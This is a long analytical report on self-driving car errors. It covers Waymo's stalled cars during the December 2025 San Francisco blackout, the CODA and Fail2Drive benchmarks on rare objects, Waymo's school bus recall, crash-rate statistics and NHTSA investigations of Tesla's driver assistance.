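On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across almost a third of the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But sometimes a car first sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer.

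According to the timeline Waymo (2026) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number, and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

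Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stop needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car manually. According to the filing, the total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, most crossings would not have involved a long wait.

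The consequences for the city were still serious. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that one robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that emergency dispatchers spent almost three hours on 31 calls to Waymo. These details are second-hand. In its filing, Waymo mentions two cars that emergency workers moved themselves and says it cannot speculate about the workers' experience.

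A small model shows why a system that worked at noon could fail at five. Suppose $N$ cars share $c$ remote staff, each answer takes $s$ minutes, and a car drives for $Z$ minutes after one answer before it needs another. When all the staff are busy, they answer $c/s$ requests a minute, so each car gets an answer every $Ns/c$ minutes. The average wait is therefore

$$W = \frac{Ns}{c} - Z.$$

In an invented example, 40 staff answer requests from 800 cars, and each answer takes half a minute. On an ordinary day, each car might request help once an hour, leaving the staff idle most of the time. In a blackout, each car might need help after every four minutes of driving, and would then wait six minutes for an answer. If the cars needed help after every eight minutes of driving, the wait would fall to two minutes. If they needed it every ten minutes or so, the queue would almost disappear. A moderate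 increase in requests can therefore turn a short delay into one long enough to block a street.

Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Answering each car separately may not clear that kind of jam.

According to Axios, Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas said at an NHTSA forum that the usual safety redundancy had been counterproductive in the blackout. She said the car should sometimes rely on its own assessment and proceed without an answer. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests.

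Marking the region makes sense because it changes the probable reason a signal looks dark. The signal may have no power, or the camera may have failed to detect a lit lamp. In the second case, cross traffic may have a green light and no reason to stop. Suppose one signal in 1,000 is normally without power, and the camera misses all the lamps of a working signal 1% of the time. Only about 9% of the signals that look dark would then be without power, so asking for confirmation is sensible. If 90% of signals in the region have lost power, the figure rises to 99.9%, and asking adds little.

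The benefit is smaller at the edge of the blackout or as power returns. If only 10% of signals are out, about 8% of those that look dark are working. A car that still had the area marked as blacked out would treat every signal that looks dark as a four-way stop. The new procedure therefore depends on an accurate and recent map of the outage, and the car still has to watch for cross traffic that doesn't slow down.

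Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. But in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, calls for federal regulation of remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. In the same article, Koopman says regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

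Backup staff would not be enough if the cars couldn't reach them. According to Axios, the San Francisco outage also knocked out cellular networks, and an earthquake could do the same over a larger area. A car that has lost its connection needs to be able, on its own, to cross an intersection safely when the traffic lights are out or to leave the traffic lane and park.

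## Whether training on rare cases reduces errors on new ones

Koopman and the supporters of collecting more data disagree about whether training a network on one rare case also reduces its mistakes on cases left out of the training, which an experiment could settle. They also disagree about whether the training reliably fixes even the case it targets.

In Koopman's invented example, a car can meet 100,000 equally rare kinds of surprise, and fixing those found in a billion test miles removes only 1% of the risk. This assumes that each fix covers only one kind. If the kinds instead fell into groups of 51 that the network handles alike, fixing one would also fix the other 50. The chance of meeting nothing from a particular group in a billion miles would be $e^{-0.51}$, or 60%, so fixing what the test found would remove about 40% of the risk. With groups of 501, it would remove more than 99%.

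To measure how much training on some rare cases helps with others, researchers could train the same model with and without a set of rare examples. They would then test both versions on the kinds of cases in that set, on rare kinds absent from both training sets, and on common scenes. Each published comparison described below covers only part of this.

### Unusual objects in CODA

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of 1,500 real street scenes containing nearly 6,000 unusual objects from 34 classes, including dogs, strollers, traffic cones and barriers. An object qualified if it was new to ordinary driving data sets and blocked the car's path or was about to. The team treated six classes as common. More than 90% of the objects fall outside those six, and the rest are odd examples of them. Earlier collections were smaller or less realistic. Some were made by pasting objects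 from the web into street photographs, and in one, trains and motorcycles counted as anomalies.

The main score is mean average recall. Recall is the share of the labelled objects that a detector finds. To decide whether it has found one, the test measures how much the detector's box $A$ overlaps the annotator's box $B$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}.$$

The object counts as found if the overlap reaches a threshold $t$. Average recall is the mean over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95:

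$$\text{AR} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t}\text{recall}(t).$$

This is a strict measure. If the detector draws a box of the right size but places it a fifth of its width too far left, the overlap is 0.67. The object counts as found at only four of the ten thresholds, although a car could brake for it just as well.

The best detector scored 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on images from its own ordinary data set. Even at the loosest threshold, no detector found more than about a quarter of the objects. The score did not depend on the label, so a box around a dog counted even if the detector labeled it a pedestrian.

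The 12.8% comes largely from cases chosen to be hard, so it does not estimate how often a car would miss a strange object. For most of the scenes, Li and colleagues first ran a detector and set aside whatever it recognised as a common object. They also tested detectors that use only camera images, on scenes from Germany, Singapore and China that could differ from the training images in many other ways. Some of the detectors were trained on Waymo's public data set, but their scores do not measure how Waymo's cars perform, because those cars run different software and carry lidar.

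Traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment make up most of the objects in CODA, so a detector whose labels include cones could score much better without handling anything new. Detectors trained on BDD100K, the data set with the longest list of labels, found 6.5% to 9.7% of the objects outside the six common classes, while those trained on Waymo's data found 4.3% to 7.6%. Li and colleagues credit the longer list. But the test counted everything outside the six common classes as novel, including some classes on BDD100K's list, so part of the advantage may come from detecting objects the detectors had already been trained to recognize.

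Li and colleagues also gave a single labelled example of each of the 34 classes to two methods designed to learn from few examples. Average recall on those same classes was 4.9% for one method and 6.7% for the other. With the methods of 2022, then, one example of a class was far from enough to detect it reliably.

A method that needed no labelled examples of unusual objects did better than a standard detector on one part of the data. It grouped nearby lidar points into solid objects, then used the camera to remove the background and anything already familiar. At the loosest threshold, it found 45% of the large objects in the German scenes, while the standard detector found 8%. For obstacles, detecting that something solid is there may help more than adding labels.

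Later work on these scenes has moved from drawing boxes around objects to describing what the scenes contain. *CODA-LM*, released in 2024, has models describe a scene and a particular object in it, then suggest how to drive, according to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025). A model fine-tuned for such tasks performed about as well as GPT-4V, a general model from OpenAI. Scores on these tasks cannot be compared with the 12.8%, so they do not update that figure, which comes from 2022 detectors and is a poor guide to how detectors perform in 2026.

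### Altered scenes in Fail2Drive

A detector's box around an object can be loose without causing a crash, and a perfect box doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid one. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) therefore scores the driving itself, in the simulator CARLA. It uses 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation of the kind the models trained on. The other has the same road and traffic, with one deliberate change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The changes fall into 17 new kinds of scenario, and the rules forbid training on any of them.

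A model may fail on a difficult road whether or not there is an elephant on it, so the team compared paired routes and could attribute the difference in results to the change between them. They ran seven learned models three times each. The table gives the share of routes each model completed successfully.

| Model | What it receives | Familiar | Altered | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
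| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object data from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
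| Average | | 63.0% | 48.0% | 15.0 | 22.8% |

The headline fall of 22.8% is relative; the average fall was 15 percentage points. The relative figure allows comparison between models, but it can make a weak one look good. For example, Orion had the smallest fall, although it had already failed on almost half of the familiar routes.

A hand-written driving program succeeded on 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the altered ones, so the altered routes were possible to complete. The program has an unfair advantage over the other systems because it receives exact data from the simulator and the team had extended it to cover the new scenarios.

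Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns that recur in CARLA and have not learned what an obstacle or a free lane is. Geiger wrote in a post, "What looks like strong benchmark performance may just be strong memorization" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Mowing Down Simulated Elephants Could Help Self-Driving Cars Prepare For the Chaos*).

PlanT 2.0 provides the clearest evidence for this, because it receives the position of every object and so cannot fail to detect one. When the team removed the cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, the model's score fell from 100 to 0. This score combines the success rate with a broader measure of driving quality. TransFuser++ scored only 33 at construction sites with the warning sign in place, and 0 without it. Apparently, PlanT 2.0 had learned to change lanes in response to the cones, and TransFuser++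 in response to the sign.

When a wall blocked the road, the scores of the four strongest models fell from around 100 to 0. Most of the walls carried a photograph of a road, and several models planned to drive into the picture, including TransFuser++, even though it has lidar. On other blocked roads, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle in its way and still planned to continue at full speed. The cross-checks described in the previous section could have used the evidence available in these cases, but an end-to-end model can learn to ignore such evidence if it was rarely decisive in training.

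The falls varied widely by type of scenario. Among the same four models, the combined score fell by an average of 54% where the car needed a new kind of behaviour, such as waiting behind people walking in the lane. It fell by 34% where the car had to steer round something unfamiliar, and by 7% where it had to slow or stop for a changed object. Most models still stopped for signs partly covered by snow or stickers. Two of the detectors were more likely to treat deer and zebras as pedestrians, and so respond correctly, than pigs and crocodiles, whose outlines look less human.

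These smaller drops are evidence that learning carries over to new objects. The models learned from pedestrians in the training data to brake for some animals they had never encountered, at least where the shape was similar and braking was the right response. But each kind of scenario has only about six pairs, so the results for any one kind depend on few routes.

The models also handled distractions fairly well, such as printed pictures and cones in another lane. This group is the closest to the billboard and T-shirt cases. PlanT 2.0 still swerved for a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, probably because cones at construction sites stand in a similar position.

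It is fair to call these results memorisation, but they do not show that training on more rare examples would fail to help. Standard CARLA scenarios reuse a small set of objects, so the models could do well in training without learning a more general rule. Someone who favours collecting more rare cases could cite the results as a reason to make training data more varied. Researchers could test this directly with the benchmark's tools, outside its public ranking, by training a model on 12 of the 17 new kinds of scenario and scoring it on the other five. The hand-written program would demonstrate correct driving for the training scenarios.

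SimLingo still misread scenes despite the general knowledge its underlying vision-language model gained in pretraining. When people walked in its lane, it often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there, and it collided in 87% of those scenarios. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much SimLingo's descriptions help on an older CARLA benchmark. Producing them improved driving on 14.5% of routes, worsened it on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. Adding a small network that decides when to use language raised the success rate from 67% to 76%. This gain is substantial, but Gerstenecker and colleagues criticise benchmarks of this kind for testing models on situations they trained on.

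### Gains from adding rare examples

Training a model with and without additional data gives more direct evidence. The closest comparison to adding balloons is in *SynthDrive* (2025), which describes a system that generates artificial objects and places them in real driving scenes. Its developers added 40,026 A-frame signs, the folding boards that stand on pavements, and 19,544 warning tripods to their own driving images. The artificial data was about a fifth the size of the real training data. On rare categories, average precision, which falls when a detector draws wrong boxes or misses objects, rose by 3.5%, and average recall rose by 4.0%.

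These gains are modest for nearly 60,000 added objects. In a second test, the developers added artificial data to nuScenes, a public driving data set, and trained a detector that locates objects in three dimensions. Average precision rose by 2.1% over all classes and by 4.0% for motorcycles, which had few real examples.

The table sets these results beside the ones that measured a change in earlier sections and the single-example test from CODA.

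| Study | What was added | Scored on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthDrive* | 59,570 artificial signs and tripods | Rare categories | Precision up 3.5%, recall up 4.0% |
| *SynthDrive* | Artificial objects, 20% extra data | All classes; motorcycles | Precision up 2.1%; up 4.0% |
| Li and colleagues | One example of each of 34 classes | The same 34 classes | Recall 4.9% or 6.7% afterwards |
| *World Engine* | Recordings of rare scenes | Rare scenes | Success from 73.7% to 73.4% |
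| *World Engine* | Simulated driving in rare scenes with varied traffic | Rare scenes | Success from 73.7% to 88.9% |
| Bao and colleagues | Annotated clips of rare scenes | Rare scenes | Red and green confused in 1.3–2.9% of cases, down from 2.9–4.2% |

The results in the table support collecting rare cases, because training on them usually improves performance on similar cases, most of all when the training includes many variations of each scene.

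None of the results in the table measures performance separately on a kind of object or situation that the developers left out of training. The other signs/tripods in the *SynthDrive* test, for example, are the same kinds of object as those in training, so a detector could improve on them without becoming any better at recognising a sofa. Average results can also include gains that have little to do with rare cases. Bao and colleagues report that a score based on human ratings of the planned paths rose by an average of 1.66 across their eight models. Several of those models had no previous training for driving, so part of the gain probably came from learning to plan a path at all.

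*VLM-C4L* (2025) uses a vision-language model to select 1,202 images with glare and 2,509 with fog from CODA as additional training data. The test covers vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so it can show whether a detector gets better at detecting familiar objects in bad conditions, but not whether it gets better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

An experiment by Hein and colleagues, described earlier, tested whether a fix carries over to new cases, though with small images unrelated to driving. Training a network to have low confidence in noise lowered its confidence in noise but left it highly confident about photographs of unfamiliar objects. Noise is very unlike a photograph, so training on examples closer to the new case might have carried over better, as training on pedestrians did to deer in Fail2Drive.

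The quality of artificial examples also limits how much they help. *RealDriveSim* (2025) compares detectors trained only on artificial images and tested on real street photographs. On the Cityscapes data set, their average precision ranged from 9.9% to 48.6%, depending on which artificial data set was used for training. For lidar, *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) notes that earlier attempts to train on artificial data and then fine-tune on real data did no better than using real data alone. If generated balloons look or reflect laser pulses differently from real ones, the network might learn to recognise generated balloons rather than real ones.

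### Waymo and the school buses

The fullest public record of a company trying to correct one specific error concerns school buses. When a school bus in Texas flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers have to stop and wait while children get on or off. School buses are common, but this rule is an exception to how a car normally responds to a bus.

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. Its cars already had a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the new predictions sometimes caused the software to treat a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

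The error was a side effect of a change elsewhere in the software, since the older feature had not caused this behaviour until the predictions changed. The error also came from the decision to move, because the car had responded to the bus at first.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA (2025) thought similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over moving out of its way. Waymo's report does not mention new training data, so the fix may have been a changed rule. In December, Waymo declared a formal recall for the update it had already installed.

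The Austin school district could track illegal passes because all its buses have cameras that record passing vehicles. It had documented 19 by the time it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads during school travel hours. Topka, NHTSA's director of defect investigations, cited that count in her questions to the company. Waymo declined the district's request, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 20 November, the district complained that five passes had occurred since Waymo's 5 November letter about the software update. Some of those could have involved cars that didn't yet have the update, because installation took until 17 November.

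In early December, Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation, offered Waymo his buses and parking lot for tests. Waymo brought two cars and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) dates the most recent violations to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. On 19 December, a car slowed but did not stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026).

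Waymo described the session as a "data collection of various light patterns and conditions" and in January was still reviewing what it had learned. It has not said whether the recordings had entered the training data, or reached the cars, before the later violations, so those violations don't show that training on the buses failed. Light patterns matter for recognising that a bus has its signals on, whereas the November update changed how a car decides between staying still and moving. Waymo may have been dealing with a second cause that the recall had not covered.

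The violation on 12 January fits that explanation. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for the bus and asked remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car's uncertainty had correctly led it to stop, but the worker's answer overrode that. More training images would not have corrected the answer, although a detector that recognised the signals with confidence might not have needed to ask. Koopman's warning about mistakes by remote staff applies here.

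Waymo says it saw "material improvement" after the software update. Austin's numbers are consistent with that but don't prove it. The district counted 19 violations in about the first three months of the school year and five more in the following eight weeks. Allowing for holidays, perhaps six of those eight weeks were school weeks, so the earlier rate would have produced eight or nine violations. If violations occur independently, there would be about a 15% chance of seeing five or fewer even if the rate hadn't changed. The counts also aren't adjusted for how many Waymo cars were on the road.

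A year after the update, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether it was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents under review occurred after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Several months without a citation are better evidence of improvement than the winter figures, even though the period includes the summer holidays. But a citation requires a camera or a witness, so the lack of citations doesn't prove that no car illegally passed a school bus.

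The case supports Koopman's doubt that one correction always fixes the error it targets. Waymo knew the exact problem, had help from the district and controlled every car, but some cars still passed buses afterwards. The case cannot show how often corrections fail, because successful ones rarely make the news. It also doesn't test whether a correction reduces errors on new cases, since every incident involved the same kind of vehicle with the same signals.

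### From benchmarks to cars on the road

Published results from research models could be too pessimistic or too optimistic about commercial cars, which use different software. A company such as Waymo has far more driving data than CARLA offers, adds lidar and maps, and can have a car stop and ask for help. But real streets contain more kinds of object than a benchmark does, and a company may choose its own tests.

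A detector's results can differ sharply even between two sets of real photographs. *RealDriveSim* reports that the same detector, trained on the artificial data set Synscapes, had an average precision of 44.1% on Cityscapes but only 16.7% on BDD100K. A gain of three or four percent on one data set is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do better on streets that look different.

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to the simulator, but they argue that robustness in CARLA is a necessary first step toward real driving, though not sufficient for it. That seems right for models that learned to drive in CARLA. It is less convincing for a commercial system, which might fail in a simulator because the images look artificial and still do well on a real street. They also found that testing a model on the kinds of situation it trained on can hide a large weakness, a finding that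 applies to any system that learns to drive.

The evidence from deployed cars lacks counts of encounters and errors before and after a fix. A drop in incidents isn't enough to show that a fix worked, because a company can also reduce incidents by keeping its cars away from the hazard, as Waymo did with its interim limits for flooded roads.

For common hazards, a company can record enough encounters to tell whether an update reduced errors. Suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 1,000, and an update halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 47,000 encounters before the update and another 47,000 after it. If 3,000 cars each met one stopped bus per school day, each set would take about 16 school days to collect.

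No fleet will encounter 47,000 green balloons above intersections, so a company would have to stage or simulate encounters with objects that rare. To learn whether the fix also works on lookalikes the system wasn't trained on, the company would have to leave some kinds out of training and test the system on them.

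## How often these errors cause harm on the road

Some errors will remain whatever developers do, so people also dispute whether these errors are rare and mild enough to accept, and whether they are becoming rarer per mile. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices. Speaking about crashes, he argues that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video", Smart Cities Dive reports. In November 2026, however, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because of the risk of a crash, after incidents with no reported injuries.

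### Waymo's crash record

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) claimed that its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, based on more than 220 million miles. The company's safety page now reports 95%, based on 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June. The cars drove these miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares them with everyone driving a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The figures include crashes that were another driver's fault.

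The 95% reduction is based on about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human rate is exactly right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, which is still large. The figures for single cities are much less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 serious crashes over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have had a 15% chance of having no serious crashes.

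Waymo did this analysis itself, using crash reports that federal rules require. It publishes the data so that others can check the results, and has described its methods in peer-reviewed papers. One adjustment favours the company by raising the human rate of injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that people don't report to the police. By a rough calculation, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without this adjustment, compared with 82% with it.

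The main independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 64, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. The small number of crashes alone makes that reduction uncertain, with a range of about 60% to 76%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the study had few miles, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. For crashes with injuries, the institute found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

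Neither analysis covers freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also notes that driverless cars often travel empty, so their crashes can injure fewer people. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated also fell by 82%. This answers the objection well for crashes in general, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in serious injuries comes from empty seats.

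The figures also do not establish a lower death rate. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need even if it had no deaths.

### Whether the rate is falling

*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. Part of that fall could come from a higher damage threshold for reporting crashes, which lowers the reported rate without any change in how the cars drive. Until 2025, according to IIHS, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park.

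Waymo's headline percentages are also a poor guide to the trend because they cover all its miles since the service began. Between the March and June figures, the fleet added about 50 million miles to the earlier 220 million. If its injury rate had halved in those three months, the overall reduction would have risen only from 82% to about 84%. It stayed at 82%. Allowing for rounding, the reduction for the new miles alone was probably between 80% and 85%, so Waymo's injury rate was low but not clearly falling in that period.

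### What the types of crash suggest

Different misreadings should lead to different kinds of crash. The table gives Waymo's figures for four kinds of crash with a reported injury.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference | Misreading that could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | False green; missed stop sign |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | Missed obstacle |
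| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | Person missed or mislabelled |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% | Needless stop |

The intersection figure is the best available evidence that false greens rarely injure anyone in Waymo's service. Even if false greens had caused all 15 crashes, that would be one crash per 18 million miles. The other driver may have been at fault in many of the 15.

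The smallest reduction was in crashes where another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind. The insurance institute's study found that these happened 40% less often than with human drivers, while Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often, according to Smart Cities Dive. Braking for things that aren't there could contribute to this difference. A simpler explanation is that a car can control its distance to the vehicle ahead but can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

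### How a low crash rate can hide misreadings

A misreading causes a crash only if the car acts on it and something is in the way. Let $m$ be the number of misreadings per mile, $a$ the share the car acts on and $h$ the share of those actions that end in a crash. The rate of crashes from misreadings is then

$$r = m \times a \times h.$$

Crash statistics give at most an upper limit for $r$, and many values of $m$ can produce the same $r$. Suppose all 15 intersection crashes came from false greens that the car acted on. If one in 5 of these errors injures someone, the fleet made 75, or one per 3.6 million miles. If only one in 50 does, because most happen when no cross traffic is coming, the fleet made 750, or one per 360,000 miles. Neither figure includes the false greens that the car's other checks overruled.

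The values of $a$ and $h$ can change while $m$ stays the same. If a company moves its cars from quiet streets to busy ones, $h$ rises, and an error that had been harmless for years can start to cause injuries.

Self-driving cars can cause harm without crashing. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion article, accepts that Waymo's cars crash less, but objects that crash statistics omit cases where robotaxis block emergency vehicles or bike lanes, or illegally pass school buses. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026) that in May his Waymo sped up in a construction zone with police nearby, and that he expected to die. The car eventually left the highway, so the ride would appear in crash statistics only as miles driven without a crash.

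### More miles, more incidents

Waymo's fleet now drives about as far in three months as it did in the four years the insurance institute studied, 2021 to 2024. An error that happens once in 50 million miles would have appeared about once in those four years, but at the same rate it would now appear about four times a year. Engineers would have to halve the error rate each time the fleet doubled its mileage to keep the yearly number of incidents constant.

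Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year because the cars drove many more miles. The company's crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' analysis. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that 536 of California's 572 crashes involving automated vehicles by 19 November 2026 involved a Waymo. The company runs by far the largest driverless fleet, so it would have most of the crashes even if its cars were the safest.

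The total number of incidents also matters, because that is what people on the street experience. When a robotaxi delays a fire crew, the delay is just as harmful however many miles the fleet has driven. Rates are the right measure for comparing drivers, but a city deciding how much disruption to tolerate should look at the total.

### Federal investigations of Tesla

The evidence on Tesla's driver assistance comes mostly from defect investigations. NHTSA starts with a preliminary evaluation of whether a defect may exist, and can upgrade it to an engineering analysis. A recall may follow.

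NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation of traffic violations on 7 October 2025. At that point it knew of 58 incidents, which included cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane. Fourteen of the incidents were crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. By 3 December, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

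Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action there. The repetition suggests that something about the intersection caused the errors, such as the position of the signals or a mistake in the map. A local correction would not help at another intersection with the same feature.

Under the December letter, Tesla must provide a timeline for every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include how the software classified each signal, whether that classification was accurate, and whether it conflicted with the map. This information could show whether the cause was the software misreading a signal as green or the planner failing to act on a correctly detected red light.

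NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility is further along. The agency opened it on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* gives the number of vehicles covered as 3,203,754. The investigation was still active on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

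Tesla's software is supposed to detect when its cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it either did not detect the problem or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed other crashes in which the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, an update to the warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes.

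The clearest count of braking without cause is still the 758 complaints to NHTSA mentioned earlier. Owners can report that the car braked on an empty road, but not what the software had detected.

In its descriptions of these problems, NHTSA does not attribute any event to the car mistaking an object for something else. The visibility crashes involve things the software failed to detect, and in some of the red-light complaints the car allegedly displayed the wrong colour for a real signal.

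These numbers can't be turned into an error rate either, because the complaints don't show how many miles Tesla's cars had driven with the system on. NHTSA asked Tesla for that figure. Even a rate per mile would measure the car and driver together, since a supervising driver prevents many errors from becoming incidents.

### What the reports leave out

Since 2021, a federal rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but not how many miles their cars travel. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

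The reports also take a lot of work to interpret. The insurance institute's researchers removed hundreds of duplicates and read the rest. They judged that a person would have reported only 22% of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation switched on. The institute wants a national system with standard records of crashes and mileage.

Companies can also miss crashes or report them late. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Tesla submitted its report on the fatal visibility crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, seven months later.

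Even a prompt report may establish only that the driver-assistance system was on. In New Jersey, a Tesla ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man, and Tesla's data confirm that the system was engaged (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). The data do not show whether the software missed the sign, mislabelled it, or detected it and drove on.

Recall filings describe defects that a company has already recognised, and some, such as Waymo's, leave the cause blank. Much of the remaining evidence is confidential. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. A misreading that causes no crash, complaint or recall may therefore be recorded only in the company's logs.

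### The same error in many cars

Human drivers misread things too, but police records don't show how often. About half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, and a driver who misreads a light without crashing usually leaves no record. Researchers can therefore compare human drivers and software by the harm they cause, but not by how often they misread a light or a sign.

Human drivers and self-driving cars also make errors in different patterns. David Harkey, the insurance institute's president, lists impairment, drowsiness and lapses of attention among human weaknesses. These affect different drivers at different times and places, whereas cars with the same software share their weaknesses. Two Waymo cars, for example, hit the same towed pickup minutes apart.

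Suppose 100 drivers each pass the same 100 signs and misread 1% of them at random. They make about 100 errors, roughly one at each sign. Now suppose 100 cars share software that reads 99 of the signs correctly and always misreads the other. The average error rate is the same, but all 100 errors happen at one sign, and every car will keep misreading it until someone corrects the software.

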